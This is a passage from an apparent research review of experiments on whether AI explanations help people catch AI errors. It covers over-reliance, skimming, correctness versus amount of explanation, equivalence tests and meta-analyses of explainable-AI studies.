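| Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | 10 | 7.6 |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 82 | 82 |

People gain 2.4 correct answers by accepting more of the AI's right predictions but lose 2.4 by accepting more of its wrong ones, so their accuracy stays the same. A study that reported only accuracy would find no effect, even though people catch 38% of the errors instead of 50%. Their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones (*d′*) falls only slightly, from 1.28 to 1.17, so most of the change comes from people being more willing to agree with the AI.

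The exact balance depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = share right × 3 points − share wrong × 12 points

If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, the explanation would raise accuracy by 1.5 points. At 60%, it would lower accuracy by 3 points. Researchers could therefore find that the same explanation helps, hurts or does nothing, depending on how many errors they put in the test.

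Something similar seems to have happened in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, where written explanations raised participants' agreement with the AI but not their accuracy. Participants learned after every item whether they had answered correctly, so they could have noticed when the explanations misled them.

The two increases probably did not cancel exactly, though. When an AI is right about 70% of the time, people's accuracy stays the same only if their acceptance of wrong predictions rises 2.3 times as much as their acceptance of right ones. The researchers report that acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some conditions more. If both had risen by 5 points, accuracy would have gone up by 2 points, which a study with 80 people per condition would probably be too small to detect.

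Gains and losses can also cancel in the opposite direction. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes research in which showing people the steps of an AI's work reduced blind acceptance but could also make them reject good advice. In the toxicity experiment, full and partial highlights were identical on most comments, which would have shrunk any difference in their effects even without cancellation.

### Skimming the explanation

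Explanations can't help people who don't read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025), a study of trust, found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations.

The participants saw data about university students, such as grades and tuition debt, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They answered once on their own and again after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation. The others saw how much each piece of data had affected the AI's suggestion, shown as a bar chart, a text or highlights in the data table.

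The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told people to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 45% of cases.

This doesn't mean that they were careless, because they had little reason to read on. The hidden instruction came with the easiest student, and everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer before learning that the AI agreed. This fits the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, and people who took under two seconds over their final answer were no less accurate than those who took longer.

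People spent about half as long on the advice when the AI's answer matched their own as when it differed. This is a problem for error detection because the AI sometimes makes the same mistake as the person. The person then pays less attention to the explanation, even though they would have to change their mind to catch the error.

Getting people to spend more time on an explanation may not help them detect the AI's errors. Participants took about twice as long over their final answer with highlights as with no explanation, three times as long with the bar chart and four times as long with the text. The bar chart and the text also made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer. The text persuaded people with no experience of AI, but it hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. Those who saw it switched in 77% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73% of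 the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

The comparison between formats is less reliable than it looks. Spillner and colleagues tested the text and the bar chart in a second round of data collection, after replacing their simulated AI with a real model and changing how they calculated the explanations, which may account for some of the difference. The analysis was also exploratory, and the estimate for the text is very imprecise (the text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, with an interval from 2 to 22).

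### Noticing an error and keeping the same answer

A study can also miss error detection because it measures the wrong response. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, 12 experts first scored 12 teaching videos alone on ten criteria, from factual accuracy to pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on the five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

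If clear disagreement counts as detection, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. They caught large errors much more often than small ones, detecting 55% of those that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

However, the experts rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. These rates alone would suggest that the experts could hardly tell planted errors from correct scores.

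Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without acting on it. Experts who have already given a sensible score should leave it alone in that case. The low revision rate is more concerning where the AI was right, because some experts may have passed up a useful correction. Noticing an error and doing nothing would also be much worse in a job where the AI's score stands unless someone overrides it, but this experiment did not test that situation.

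The study also can't show what the written reasons contributed, since the experts always saw them together with the scores.

### Correctness and amount

The amount of explanation may matter less than whether it is correct, since a long explanation of the wrong thing is unlikely to help. In an experiment with line charts, Baer and colleagues varied the correctness of the explanations while keeping the amount of highlighting the same.

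Each chart was a jagged line with one stretch that decided the classification. A peak there meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlight to find the right place. To make the highlight less correct, the researchers slid it sideways so that it covered part of the deciding stretch and part of the irrelevant line beside it. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more.

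| Overlap with the deciding stretch | Predictions that matched the AI | People who named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% right, so a highlight that was 70% correct was nearly worthless to the average participant. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than three quarters of the charts right. Many people didn't notice how little they had learned, and about two in five in these groups still said they understood how the AI worked.

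None of this is direct evidence about error detection, because the simulated AI never made a mistake. With a real classifier, an explanation can accurately show how the model reached its answer even when the model's reasoning is flawed, for example when it relied on an irrelevant word. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation reveals it.

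The content moderation experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to comparing amount with correctness. Adding a sentence written by GPT-3.5 to the name of the targeted group barely changed accuracy, while adding one written by an expert raised it by nearly 5 points. Correctness may not fully explain the gain, because the experts' sentences also echoed the instructions.

### No significant difference and no difference

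Many of the null results in these experiments are differences that were not statistically significant, and that alone does not rule out a large difference.

Two comparisons from Baer and colleagues' experiment illustrate this. Neither shows a significant drop in accuracy, but they justify different conclusions.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Is a loss of 10 points ruled out? |
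|---|---|---|---|
| 85% correct vs 100% | −6.6 points | −14.8 to 1.7 | No |
| 55% correct vs 70% | −1.9 points | −7.0 to 3.2 | Yes |

Before collecting data, the researchers decided that a loss of 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20 charts, would matter. They then used a non-inferiority test to check whether the data ruled out a loss that large. The first comparison is inconclusive, but the second is evidence that the further loss of correctness made little difference.

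An equivalence test does the same in both directions. Researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, preferably before they see the data, and calculate a 90% interval for the difference they observed. If the whole interval lies inside the chosen limits, they can call the two conditions equivalent for practical purposes. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the usual 5% level.)

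A rough calculation for the toxicity experiment puts the effect of adding full highlights to the prediction between about −3 and +3 points (90% interval). The two conditions would therefore pass an equivalence test with limits of ±5 points, but not one with limits of ±2 points.

Even a successful test on accuracy would not show whether more explanation helps people detect errors, because an increase in errors caught can be offset by an increase in false alarms. Researchers would have to test the share of errors caught and the share of false alarms separately.

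That takes a lot of data, because only wrong predictions count towards the errors caught. Suppose people catch about half of the errors in both conditions, and researchers want an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 5 points. The number of wrong predictions that each group must judge is then

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,700

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the standard values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. The beer-review experiment had about 800 such judgements per condition and the hotel-review experiment had 208. The calculation treats all judgements as independent. Judgements by the same person tend to be alike, so a real study would need even more.

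### What meta-analyses find

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the human supervision of AI, summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually fell short of the AI when the AI was more accurate than people, but usually beat both when people were more accurate. The toxicity experiment is an exception, since people did better than the model but gained nothing from its help. Guo and his co-authors cite the same meta-analysis for its finding that explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

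The latest meta-analysis has a slightly more positive result. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI means "explainable AI") combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Its comparison between AI predictions with and without explanations included 7,706 people. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this is a gain of just under one percentage point.

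The average effect is therefore statistically significant but small. Predictions with explanations raised accuracy much more, by 0.52 standard deviations, compared with having no AI. Most of that benefit presumably comes from the predictions.

Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or excluding many participants. The average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

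The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effects were 0.11 for explanations showing which features mattered, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides some support for this. Explanations written by a language model led to the best performance on logic problems posed in words, but no kind of help was best for every task.

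Haag's meta-analysis compared types of explanation, not lengths, so it can't show whether longer explanations work better than short ones. It also measured overall accuracy, so, as with the hotel reviews, the small average gain doesn't necessarily mean that people caught more errors.
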